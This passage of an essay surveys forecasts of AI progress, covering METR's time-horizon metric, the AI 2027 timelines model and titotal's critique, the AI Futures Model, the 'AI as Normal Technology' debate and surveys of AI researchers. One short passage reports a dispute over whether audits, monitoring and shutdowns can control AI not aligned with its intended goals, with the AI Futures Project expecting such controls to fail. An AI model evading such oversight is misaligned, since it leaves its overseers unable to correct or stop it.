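By 2025 forecasters could extrapolate from METR's time horizon, a measure of what AI systems actually do. To calculate it, METR first paid people to carry out software tasks, with bonuses for speed or success. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful people's times, according to a review of METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR then gave the same tasks to twelve language models released between 2019 and 2025. The models' time horizon doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

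The horizon comes from a fitted curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*),

where *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the length at which the chance is 50 percent, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for 80 percent success is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). For a model with a 50 percent horizon of eight hours, that is two hours if *β* is 1, but only half an hour if *β* is 0.5. Anyone who uses the horizon in a forecast therefore has to decide how reliable an AI system must be.

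The test set has few tasks at the lengths that matter most. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where most of the progress of 2025 took place. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the whole set from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31.

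The definition of a horizon can matter even more than the tasks. In another LessWrong discussion, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, participants compared how fast success falls with task length for AI and for people. The figure in the title, about 840,000 years, is hard to take literally, but it shows how much two measures of the same systems can differ.

### The AI 2027 model and its critics

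In April 2025 a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The group supported the scenario with a model of when a *superhuman coder* would arrive. This is an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two methods extended METR's trend until the horizon was long enough for such a coder.

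The forecasters had to choose how long that was. Eli Lifland chose ten years, and his co-author Nikola chose a month and a half. They also had to choose a curve. On one, the horizon doubled every four and a half months. On the other, the first doubling took four and a half months and each later one took 10 percent less time than the one before. The second curve is *superexponential*, meaning that it grows faster than an exponential.

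The table shows how long each combination takes from a horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025. Horizons are measured at 80 percent success, and a year has 2,000 working hours. The table leaves out the model's later adjustments, such as the effect of AI on the speed of AI research.

| Horizon required | Constant doubling time | Doubling time shrinks by 10 percent each time |
|---|---|---|
| A month and a half | 45 months | 29 months |
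| Ten years | 73 months | 37 months |

The same starting figures give estimates from about two and a half to six years, depending on two choices that METR's data do not settle.

In June 2025 the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected most strongly to the superexponential curve. Each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, just as the shrinking rounds in Bostrom's intelligence explosion add up to a finite time. A forecaster could start with a horizon of a nanosecond and require one of a trillion years for a superhuman coder, and the curve would still reach it before the end of 2029. That doesn't prove the curve wrong over a short period, but forecasters need a good reason to choose it.

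titotal then fitted that curve and a different superexponential one to METR's eleven data points. Both matched the data about equally well. By 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Six further stories about AI progress, each with its own reasons for trusting some points more than others, put superhuman coders anywhere from less than a year away to ten years away, or never. With so few points, the forecaster's choice of curve can affect the date more than the measurements do.

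Other objections concerned how the model worked. Its formula for AI's contribution to research implied that progress in 2025 was 66 percent faster than in 2022, whereas Nikola estimated the contribution at 3 to 30 percent. The second method's simulations used the forecasters' own estimates of when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, although the method appeared to use a curve fitted to scores on that test.

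AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts some of this. The group paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. Correcting these, and a few smaller ones the group found itself, moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder in the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to about 30 percent. The group also agreed that many curves fit the data.

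It still defended superexponential growth, however, and said the original weight of 45 percent was too low. Its first argument is that METR measures the length of a task by how long people take to do it, so AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate can't become infinite in a finite time. Its second argument is that long tasks draw on similar skills, so going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should require fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks.

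titotal doubted both arguments. METR grades AI systems on how often they succeed, not on whether they beat people, so a very capable system could still have a finite horizon. Long tasks might also be harder for language models than for people, because there are fewer worked examples to learn from. The argument from infinite horizons has a further weakness, which is that it assumes AI will one day outperform people at every length. If so, growth has to speed up at some point, but that point could be next year or decades away. The argument from shared skills is more useful for a forecast, because researchers could test it on tasks of a few days or weeks.

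The two sides also disagree about whether such a model is worth having. titotal thinks people should not base decisions on models that lack strong theoretical or empirical support, and recommends plans that would work in many different futures. The group answers that people cannot avoid assumptions about dates. Someone deciding whether to spend three years at law school is already guessing what AI will do to legal careers. Having to guess is a good reason to make the guess explicit, but it doesn't make the guess accurate.

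### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced the model with *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The new model starts from METR's trend but links the horizon to effective compute instead of the date. If companies run short of chips, money or electricity, effective compute grows more slowly and so does the horizon. If AI systems speed up the research, both grow faster. The model's first milestone is an *automated coder*, AI that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI project.

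After that, the model estimates how quickly AI acquires *research taste*, the ability to choose promising directions and experiments. When AI also matches the best human researchers at this, it can do all the research on AI software. The last stage simulates how fast AI then improves. Only some of the model's numbers come from data, and the authors describe the rest as intuitive guesses.

With Lifland's numbers, the model's median date for an automated coder was late 2030. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the group's forecasters, got 2029 from the model using his own numbers and moved his forecast to 2030.

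Kokotajlo also replaced the superexponential curve with an exponential one and kept everything else the same. This moved the date five years later, to 2034. When he used the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, the exponential curve gave 2030. He called the METR trend the best single source of evidence but said he was "quite nervous" about relying on it so much. One problem is that improving on some tasks can shorten a model's measured horizon, because the improvement changes the slope of the fitted curve.

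The new model put the arrival of a superhuman coder roughly three to five years later than the old one did. The group attributed this more to changes in the model than to new evidence about AI. About two of the five years came from modelling AI as speeding up research less before full automation. The old model had also assumed that software improvements would not get harder to find, which leaves out the difficulty central to Bostrom's condition for an intelligence explosion.

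The new model includes that difficulty. If AI has taken over the research and only its research taste improves, each doubling of research speed takes 20 percent longer than the last in the median case. In 38 percent of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last, so research taste alone could produce an explosion. In the other simulations, growth in compute and better coding could still produce rapid progress.

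### Extrapolating the speed-up in coding

By August 2026 the group preferred to start from *coding uplift* instead, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. The disagreement about superexponential growth could also change the date enormously.

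Their simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. An uplift of one means no speed-up, so subtracting one leaves only AI's contribution. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

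This method is less sensitive to the threshold. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median figure in the full model, delays the date by less than four months. The weak point is the estimate of present uplift. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 gave an average of 4, but the forecasters thought that employees probably overestimate their uplift. With Kokotajlo's other figures unchanged, a present uplift of 1.2 moves the date to the spring of 2029, and 1.04 moves it to the spring of 2030.

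The group also extrapolated the revenue of AI companies. The team that built the December model had made a rough calculation of this kind. It starts with revenue of about $20 billion a year, which grows 4.1-fold annually and reaches $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The team acknowledged that every earlier fast-growing technology sector had eventually levelled off. It is also unclear how much revenue would indicate that AGI had arrived.

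All three methods gave similar dates for an automated coder, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would count for more if different people had chosen the inputs. The forecasters' overall medians still ranged from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Lifland, assuming that companies go as fast as they technically can. Even after years of work on these models, Lifland gave an 80 percent range of June 2027 to October 2070.

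### When simple extrapolation beats doubt

Trend lines can still be useful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 50 minutes in early 2025. Doubling every seven months would have taken the frontier to about seven hours by the end of 2026, but the measurements that Clark reported for 2026 had already reached twelve hours. METR's plain exponential was therefore too slow, though it was closer than a forecast that progress would stop. The steepest of titotal's six curves was too fast. It reached superhuman coders by the middle of 2026, but in August Lifland and colleagues still expected even an automated coder to come later.

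Early in 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued in a preprint that METR's apparent exponential was an S-curve about to level off. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic released new models the same day, and both continued the trend. The essay treats these results as a refutation. They did refute the claim that a plateau was imminent, but an S-curve with a higher ceiling would look the same at this stage.

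Cotra's critics had similar trouble. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a new approach to AI to make her calculations irrelevant, just as building an aeroplane took new methods rather than more spending on those available in 1900. Alexander finds that no new approach had done so by 2026 and that performance had mostly kept improving predictably with effective compute. Yudkowsky was right, however, that her date was probably too late. He had argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

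Older forecasts based on the brain's computing power have a more mixed record. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he postponed the date by 30 years, to 2040. Around 2000 Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg both predicted the late 2020s. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* rates this record as surprisingly good compared with what most people expected at the time, but that judgement depends on AGI arriving fairly soon.

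Compute trends might be more dependable than most. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, argues that they carry predictive information because they follow from hardware economics and large investments. It also warns that nobody has independently validated the influential models built on these trends. Nordmann had noticed that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, partly fulfilled itself because the computer industry used it as a roadmap. Plans for data centres may sustain compute trends in a similar way, as long as companies can pay for them.

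None of this shows how far ahead we can trust a trend. The group behind the AI Futures Model guesses, as a rule of thumb, that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. METR's series begins with a model from 2019, so by the end of 2025 the rule supported projections to about 2032. The workshop on brain-computer interfaces had four years of data but projected fourteen years ahead.

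## Do critics of AI reason in the same way?

Many critics of AI also draw conclusions from technology that does not yet exist. Some accept the boosters' account of what AI will be able to do but expect the result to be terrible instead of wonderful. Others reject that account and offer a different forecast, such as a plateau in AI's abilities, slow adoption or a collapse.

A few critics decline to forecast at all. When the educator Sal Khan predicted that AI would displace more workers than many people realise, Newport replied "says who?" in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* and resolved to write about the effects of existing technology instead. This avoids speculation, but it cannot show that Khan is wrong. Newport comes closer to that when he examines Khan's examples, such as self-driving taxis, which need slow and costly mapping of each city.

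### Criti-hype

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term *criti-hype* for criticism that repeats promoters' exaggerated claims but presents the effects as bad instead of good. *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a Vice podcast episode with Vinsel, lists social media, biogenetics and AI among the technologies that people say could ruin us all.

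Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects criti-hype to a complaint by the writer Cory Doctorow about Meta, the owner of Facebook. Meta attracts investors by claiming that its technology is amazingly good at making people buy things, and Doctorow mocks this supposed technology as a "mind-control ray". A critic who warns that Facebook controls people's minds has accepted Meta's sales pitch. If the advertisements work much less well than Meta claims, the warning is wrong and also helps Meta raise money.

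Vinsel also criticizes how researchers choose their topics. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, a summary of an essay he wrote in 2024, academics who publicly deplore the harms of technology often study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use and are not yet harming anyone. Nordmann and Rip had made a similar complaint about the ethicists of mind-reading machines. This complaint is about priorities, so it could be fair even if some of the hyped claims turned out to be true.

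Some critics of AI take the charge further and say that warnings of catastrophe help to sell the product, because a system that could kill everyone must be very powerful, and customers and investors want powerful systems. In 2023 Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI, instead accused some chief executives of warning of danger because regulation would protect their companies from start-ups and open-source competitors. In September 2026, when warnings about AI safety dominated public debate, President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, thinks that such enthusiasm and the warnings both depend on misleading metaphors, which distract people from practical regulation.

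But a warning can be true even when it is useful to a company. Companies that sell smoke alarms benefit from the fear of fire, and fire is a real danger. A commercial motive is a reason to check a claim carefully, but it doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

The commercial explanation also fits some warnings poorly. Hinton left Google the same month he signed the extinction statement. In 2026, as Sinha recounts, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That July, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the proposal would slow research, force AI companies to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries. A wish to sell AI does not explain these warnings or a proposal to slow research, though the people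 behind them may still be wrong.

Calling a claim hype doesn't answer it either, because the word assumes that the claim is exaggerated. Arguments about where an idea came from have a similar weakness. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "artificial intelligence" has been a marketing term since 1956, when John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a label that would appeal to a funder and cover a varied set of projects. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, trace current debates to the science fiction of the 1990s and call it a scandal that Vinge's dream of a singularity still shapes them.

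Bender's history does support some caution about the label "AI". It covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess and write text, so success in one of these areas is weak evidence about another. But neither history can show whether a particular system will be able to do a given job in 2030. Critics have to check each of the boosters' claims separately. For example, METR has measured AI's progress on long programming tasks, so a critic who accepts that progress is relying on more than marketing.

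### The forecast of slow change

The best-known alternative to the boosters' forecast is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who earlier wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*. The Knight First Amendment Institute published the essay in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy and society over decades. They call this their median outcome and give no probabilities.

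"AI as Normal Technology" divides the path from research to social change into stages. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models, and companies turn them into products. People and organisations then start using the products, and adoption spreads as firms, habits and laws change. The paper argues that each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, so a sudden advance in methods would not produce a sudden change in the economy.

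Some of their evidence for slow adoption comes from decisions where mistakes can do serious harm. They had collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. A tool from the health software company Epic shows why caution can be sensible. It was built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests its predictions partly reflected what doctors had already concluded.

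The other main evidence is historical. Electricity took nearly 40 years to raise measured productivity after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor saw signs of a similar delay with AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

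They also expect limits on how fast companies can develop products. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any person. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but developing them took more than two decades because crashes are dangerous. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy may require experiments on people, and societies will limit how much AI can speed these up. AI research itself might slow down, because a study of more than a billion citations found that new ideas have more trouble gaining attention in fields that publish more papers, and the number of AI papers was doubling in less than two years.

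These observations are about the past and present, but the claim that AI will spread as slowly as electricity did is a projection. It assumes that AI won't remove the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction is easier to test than most claims in this debate, because AI systems and people can answer the same questions.

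### The reply from the authors of *AI 2027*

Later in 2025, the AI Futures Project answered six of the essay's claims in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Two of the claims concern the policy question of whether governments should prepare for speculative or distant risks. The other four are mostly about what AI will be able to do and how quickly people will use it.

The group argues that the speed of adoption depends on the boldest users, not the most cautious. Hospitals may take years to buy a prediction tool, but in one study 76 percent of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In separate surveys, 62 percent of programmers used AI to help them code, and 51 percent of government employees used it daily or several times a week. The group also thinks that adoption matters most in AI companies, governments and the armed forces. An AI company can use a new model in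 its own research immediately.

The group answers the argument about self-driving cars by pointing out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, sometimes in ten or twenty hours. If people can learn that quickly, the long history of self-driving cars may show only that AI learns inefficiently from experience, which could change. A reader who had taught adults to ride motorcycles objected that beginners already have many of the skills they need. When they look where they want to go, their bodies make steering movements that nobody taught them. If that is right, a teenager's twenty hours are only the last part of the learning, and the example is weaker evidence of how quickly AI could learn to drive.

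Narayanan and Kapoor also consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent. They argue that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale, and that people become more capable by using tools, including AI. The group replies that size has no single scale either, since it can mean height, weight or volume, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. This answers the claim of incoherence well, but it doesn't show that AI will greatly surpass people at any particular task, and the group concedes that forecasting ability could already be near its limit.

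Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that people can control advanced AI with measures such as audits, monitoring and automatic shutdowns, even if the AI is not aligned with the goals people intend it to pursue. The group agrees that such controls would help at first, but expects them to fail against AI that is far more capable than people.

That expectation depends on the group's biggest disagreement with the essay. The group thinks that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and that this will make most claims about what AI cannot do irrelevant. As evidence, it cites its own forecasts, which depend partly on the forecasters' guesses. It also writes that all its adoption figures "are the lowest they will ever be", which is another forecast, though it reads like a statement of fact.

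### The argument over adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that people confuse having access to AI with using it in ways that change their work. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but it counted uses such as transcribing dictated notes. Only 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023.

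Both sets of figures could be accurate, because the number of people who use AI at all can grow much faster than the amount of work they do with it. The amount of work matters more for predicting economic growth. But neither set is much help in predicting the self-improvement that the AI Futures Project expects, which would begin inside a few companies. Measurements of how much AI speeds up research at those companies would be far more relevant than surveys of doctors.

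The two sides restated their expectations together in November 2025, in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expected AI to transform the world radically within a decade, possibly with superintelligence and Dyson swarms. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to bring the gradual economic growth that has followed other inventions.

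Since then Narayanan has attached a clearer condition to his forecast. The original essay said that its argument for slow effects would hold even if progress in AI methods sped up without limit. In the September guide, he and Kapoor acknowledged that they were more likely to be wrong if AI learned to improve itself. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave self-improvement as an example. He still argued that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

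Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) made the most recent statement from this side in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation in November. They call advanced AI transformative and say that institutions will have to change dramatically to adapt to it. They still expect the pace to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by AI's abilities, but they list the prospects of self-improvement among the matters that need evidence.

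*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's 2026 proposal, recommends delaying superintelligence. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and each checks that the other complies. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a decade of work on making it safe. The proposal is not a forecast of what governments will do, but it assumes that superintelligence is possible and that governments can postpone it, the second of which Vinge's argument about competition would rule out.

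The word "normal" makes the disagreement harder to follow. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* points out that Narayanan seems to expect gradual progress, over a few decades, towards systems that can replace people in much of what they do. Few people would call that normal. Watters (2026) also rejects the label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a series of critical perspectives on AI in education. Narayanan and Kapoor say "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, and they do not consider themselves sceptics.

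### Fisher and Severini's classification

Fisher and Severini ask who expects AI to transform society, setting aside whether AI will be good or bad. They call people who expect this *transformationalists*, and distinguish strong and weak forms of both this view and scepticism about it.

| Position | Belief about the long-term future |
|---|---|
| Strong transformationalist | AI will inevitably transform society |
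| Weak transformationalist | AI will probably transform society, but this is not certain |
| Weak sceptic | Long-term forecasts are worth making, but the transformationalists use the wrong model or rate of growth |
| Strong sceptic | Nobody can make meaningful long-term forecasts, or shorter-term ones deserve priority |

Vinge, Kurzweil and Altman belong in the first row, and Bostrom in the second. The main example given of a weak sceptic is Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose early research supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's 2005 book. Modis thinks Kurzweil mistook the middle of an S-curve for endless exponential growth. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the curve will take to flatten. Modis's method also involves speculation, and his 2005 estimate that internet use would level off at around 72 percent was too low. The strong sceptics include the philosopher Margaret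 Boden and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to the next ten years.

Fisher and Severini think that three questions divide these camps and that science cannot settle any of them. One is whether intelligence can exist outside biology and, if so, whether people could recognise it. From the 1980s, the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn argued that attempts to build it would fail. Bostrom answers that even if they were right, superintelligence could still come from improving biological brains, though it would be slower than a machine because transistors work tens of millions of times faster than neurons.

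Forecasters must also decide how much of the past and future to cover. Kurzweil extends his trend back to the Big Bang, whereas Acemoglu looks only a decade ahead.

The remaining question is how technology will progress in the long run. In Fisher and Severini's simple model, progress accelerates if new ideas multiply faster than the bottlenecks that hold innovation back, and stagnates if the bottlenecks multiply faster. If the two keep pace, growth stays steady. Sceptics can cite a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years. Research effort would then have to double in that time to keep progress constant. Bostrom's first condition for an intelligence explosion depends on the similar question of whether AI could supply that effort.

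Some sceptics expect AI's abilities to stall or decline. Acemoglu argues that where nobody can easily measure success, AI will learn by copying people and so won't surpass them. The argument doesn't apply to chess, where every game has a clear result. Other researchers warn of *model collapse*, in which AI systems that train on text written by AI get worse and repeat themselves. This could happen, but predicting that it will assumes that companies cannot find or produce enough good data.

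### Who has more to prove?

Fisher and Severini conclude that strong transformationalists carry a heavy burden of argument. They must show that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that history follows a stable long-term pattern, and that technology will keep growing exponentially, and they must be certain of all this.

Anyone who calls the transformation inevitable does carry a heavy burden of proof, since one realistic way for it to fail is enough to refute them. But much of that burden comes from claiming certainty, and a philosopher who says that no machine could ever be intelligent makes an equally sweeping claim. Boden and Acemoglu have less to prove because they mostly decline to forecast, so the strong forms of the two positions are not really comparable. If they also predicted that society will stay much as it is, they would need evidence for that too.

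People who merely think transformative AI is likely don't have to prove as much as Fisher and Severini require. They have to show what a machine will do to society, but not whether it is truly intelligent. They can extrapolate from a few years of measurements, as the AI Futures Project does, without a theory of all history. And they need exponential growth to last only until AI is capable enough to transform society. Narayanan and Kapoor also have to show that the bottlenecks they found in hospitals and factories will matter inside AI companies too.

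Some writers now think sceptics have more to prove. The blog post *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) argues that people should no longer start by assuming AI can't do a given task. It suggests paying people to record themselves doing the task and then training AI on the recordings. Proposing a method is a better argument than saying nobody has proved the task impossible for AI. But theahura also considers it "almost tautological" that no jobs will be left if AI can do everything better than people. Whether any jobs remain would also depend on what AI costs, what the law allows and whether customers want to deal with a person.

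Narayanan and Kapoor say that their thesis is "almost tautological" to readers who share their view of how technology affects society. They note that people with contradictory worldviews can each find their own almost tautological. Stripped down, their thesis is mainly that AI changes society when people use it, not when companies develop it. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't imply that the change will take decades.

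Fisher and Severini have another reason for wanting strong evidence. They argue that companies and governments that believe AGI is inevitable will race to build it first, and that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

### Motivated reasoning

There is some direct evidence that feelings influence these views. Hinton has said that the difference between optimists and pessimists about AI is a matter of mood, and that he is "mildly depressed". *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. The author admits to wanting this too, but offers no evidence about other readers.

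Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a surge of interest in their essay after many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing. This seemed strange to them because they predict slow effects even if AI keeps improving rapidly. Some readers had apparently treated the disappointment as support for an argument that does not depend on it.

Other claims about motives are accusations. Andreessen calls people who fear AI "naive ideologues" or "self-interested opportunists", but he has money at stake himself. The AI critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres attribute techno-optimism to a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism and eugenics. The optimists' forecasts could be correct even if Gebru and Torres are right about where the optimism comes from.

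Both sides of the adoption dispute have reputations to protect. Narayanan and Kapoor call the essay the most influential thing either of them has done. They renamed their newsletter after it and planned a 2027 book on the same framework. The AI Futures Project became widely known through *AI 2027*, which US Vice President JD Vance read. Yet both sides have changed their minds in public. The AI Futures Project moved its predicted dates later after titotal's criticism. Narayanan and Kapoor first dismissed the feeling that AI is spreading unusually fast as a cognitive bias, but later concluded it had a real cause, which is that people now have to decide whether to use each new tool as soon as it appears. They still think actual use is spreading slowly. In 2025, they wrote that each side seemed to grow more certain of its own interpretation as more evidence came out.

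## Why are the conclusions hard to test?

More evidence has not settled the argument over adoption, partly because each side's largest claims are about events that have not happened. Nobody can yet check whether superintelligence would end poverty or end humanity, or whether society would absorb advanced AI as slowly as it absorbed electricity. Wording forecasts better would remove some of the obstacles to testing them, but others come from the events themselves.

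### Distant dates and undefined terms

A forecast with a distant date can't be checked for a long time. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports on a spring 2026 survey of its panel of AI experts. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it by 2050. If AGI still hadn't arrived in 2060, that would contradict neither number. Altman's prediction of an "unimaginably great" future is harder still to test because it has no date.

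Other forecasts give a clear date for an undefined event. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), Lee (2026) points out that the review doesn't define AGI, so it is unclear how to grade the prediction. The omission is odd because Benaich grades his own predictions every year, and counts a prediction with several conditions as correct only if it meets all of them.

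People can also be predicting different stages of the same process. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

The institute's panel used a strict definition of AGI: a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. That would be very hard to measure, so AGI counts as having arrived once more than half the panel agree that it exists.

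However, forecasting a vote is different from forecasting an event. In 2025 the institute asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. It reported the average answer, 23 percent, as the chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that someone could be sure 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" and still consider rapid progress very unlikely. The institute later corrected the wording.

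### Why one survey gave both 2047 and 2116

Small differences in a question can move the answer by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation, which the survey called full automation of labour, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

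For both questions, respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Since an occupation consists of tasks, machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. On that reading, the date for jobs should be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 69 years later.

Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, though similar gaps appeared in 2016 and 2022. Only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people who estimated when full automation would happen had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. In a preprint of the same title, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that some people may have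 been thinking about adoption despite the instruction not to.

The form of the question also mattered. Half the respondents named the years by which they thought an advance had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of happening. The other half gave probabilities for years the survey had chosen. For machines that beat people at every task, answers to the first form put even odds 17 years away, and answers to the second put them 34 years away. That difference is larger than the much-discussed shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, in which the date from both forms combined became 13 years earlier. The shift still reflects a real change in the answers, because both surveys used both forms.

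*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) combined the answers about tasks and occupations and got a median of 2073, with a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. It also found that the 2047 date had been reported far more widely than 2116, so many readers have seen only the earlier of two inconsistent dates. Sarma and colleagues warn about definitions, but at one point they describe the 2047 target as AI that can do most professions as well as a typical person, which is a much easier target and comes from an older survey.

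Wording may affect estimates of risk even more. *A major flaw* describes a 2023 study in which the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered with a percentage. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being killed by lightning, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), from the group that runs the survey of AI researchers, replies that this effect has appeared only once. It adds that people who meant a tiny chance would have entered 0 or 1 percent, not 5. This is a reasonable defence of the percentages, but it doesn't explain why the same question produced such different answers.

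AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but its blog still listed none in May 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a different survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. That finding is about policy, so it can't be used to update the dates.

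The institute's expert panel offers newer dates, but its 2050 is hard to compare with 2047. It covers only non-physical work, and it assumes that AGI arrives this century. Including the 20 percent chance that it doesn't moves even odds to about 2057. (The conditional probability has to reach 62.5 percent, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, and that is halfway between the panel's 50 percent date of 2050 and its 75 percent date of 2065.)

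### Conditional forecasts and events that happen once

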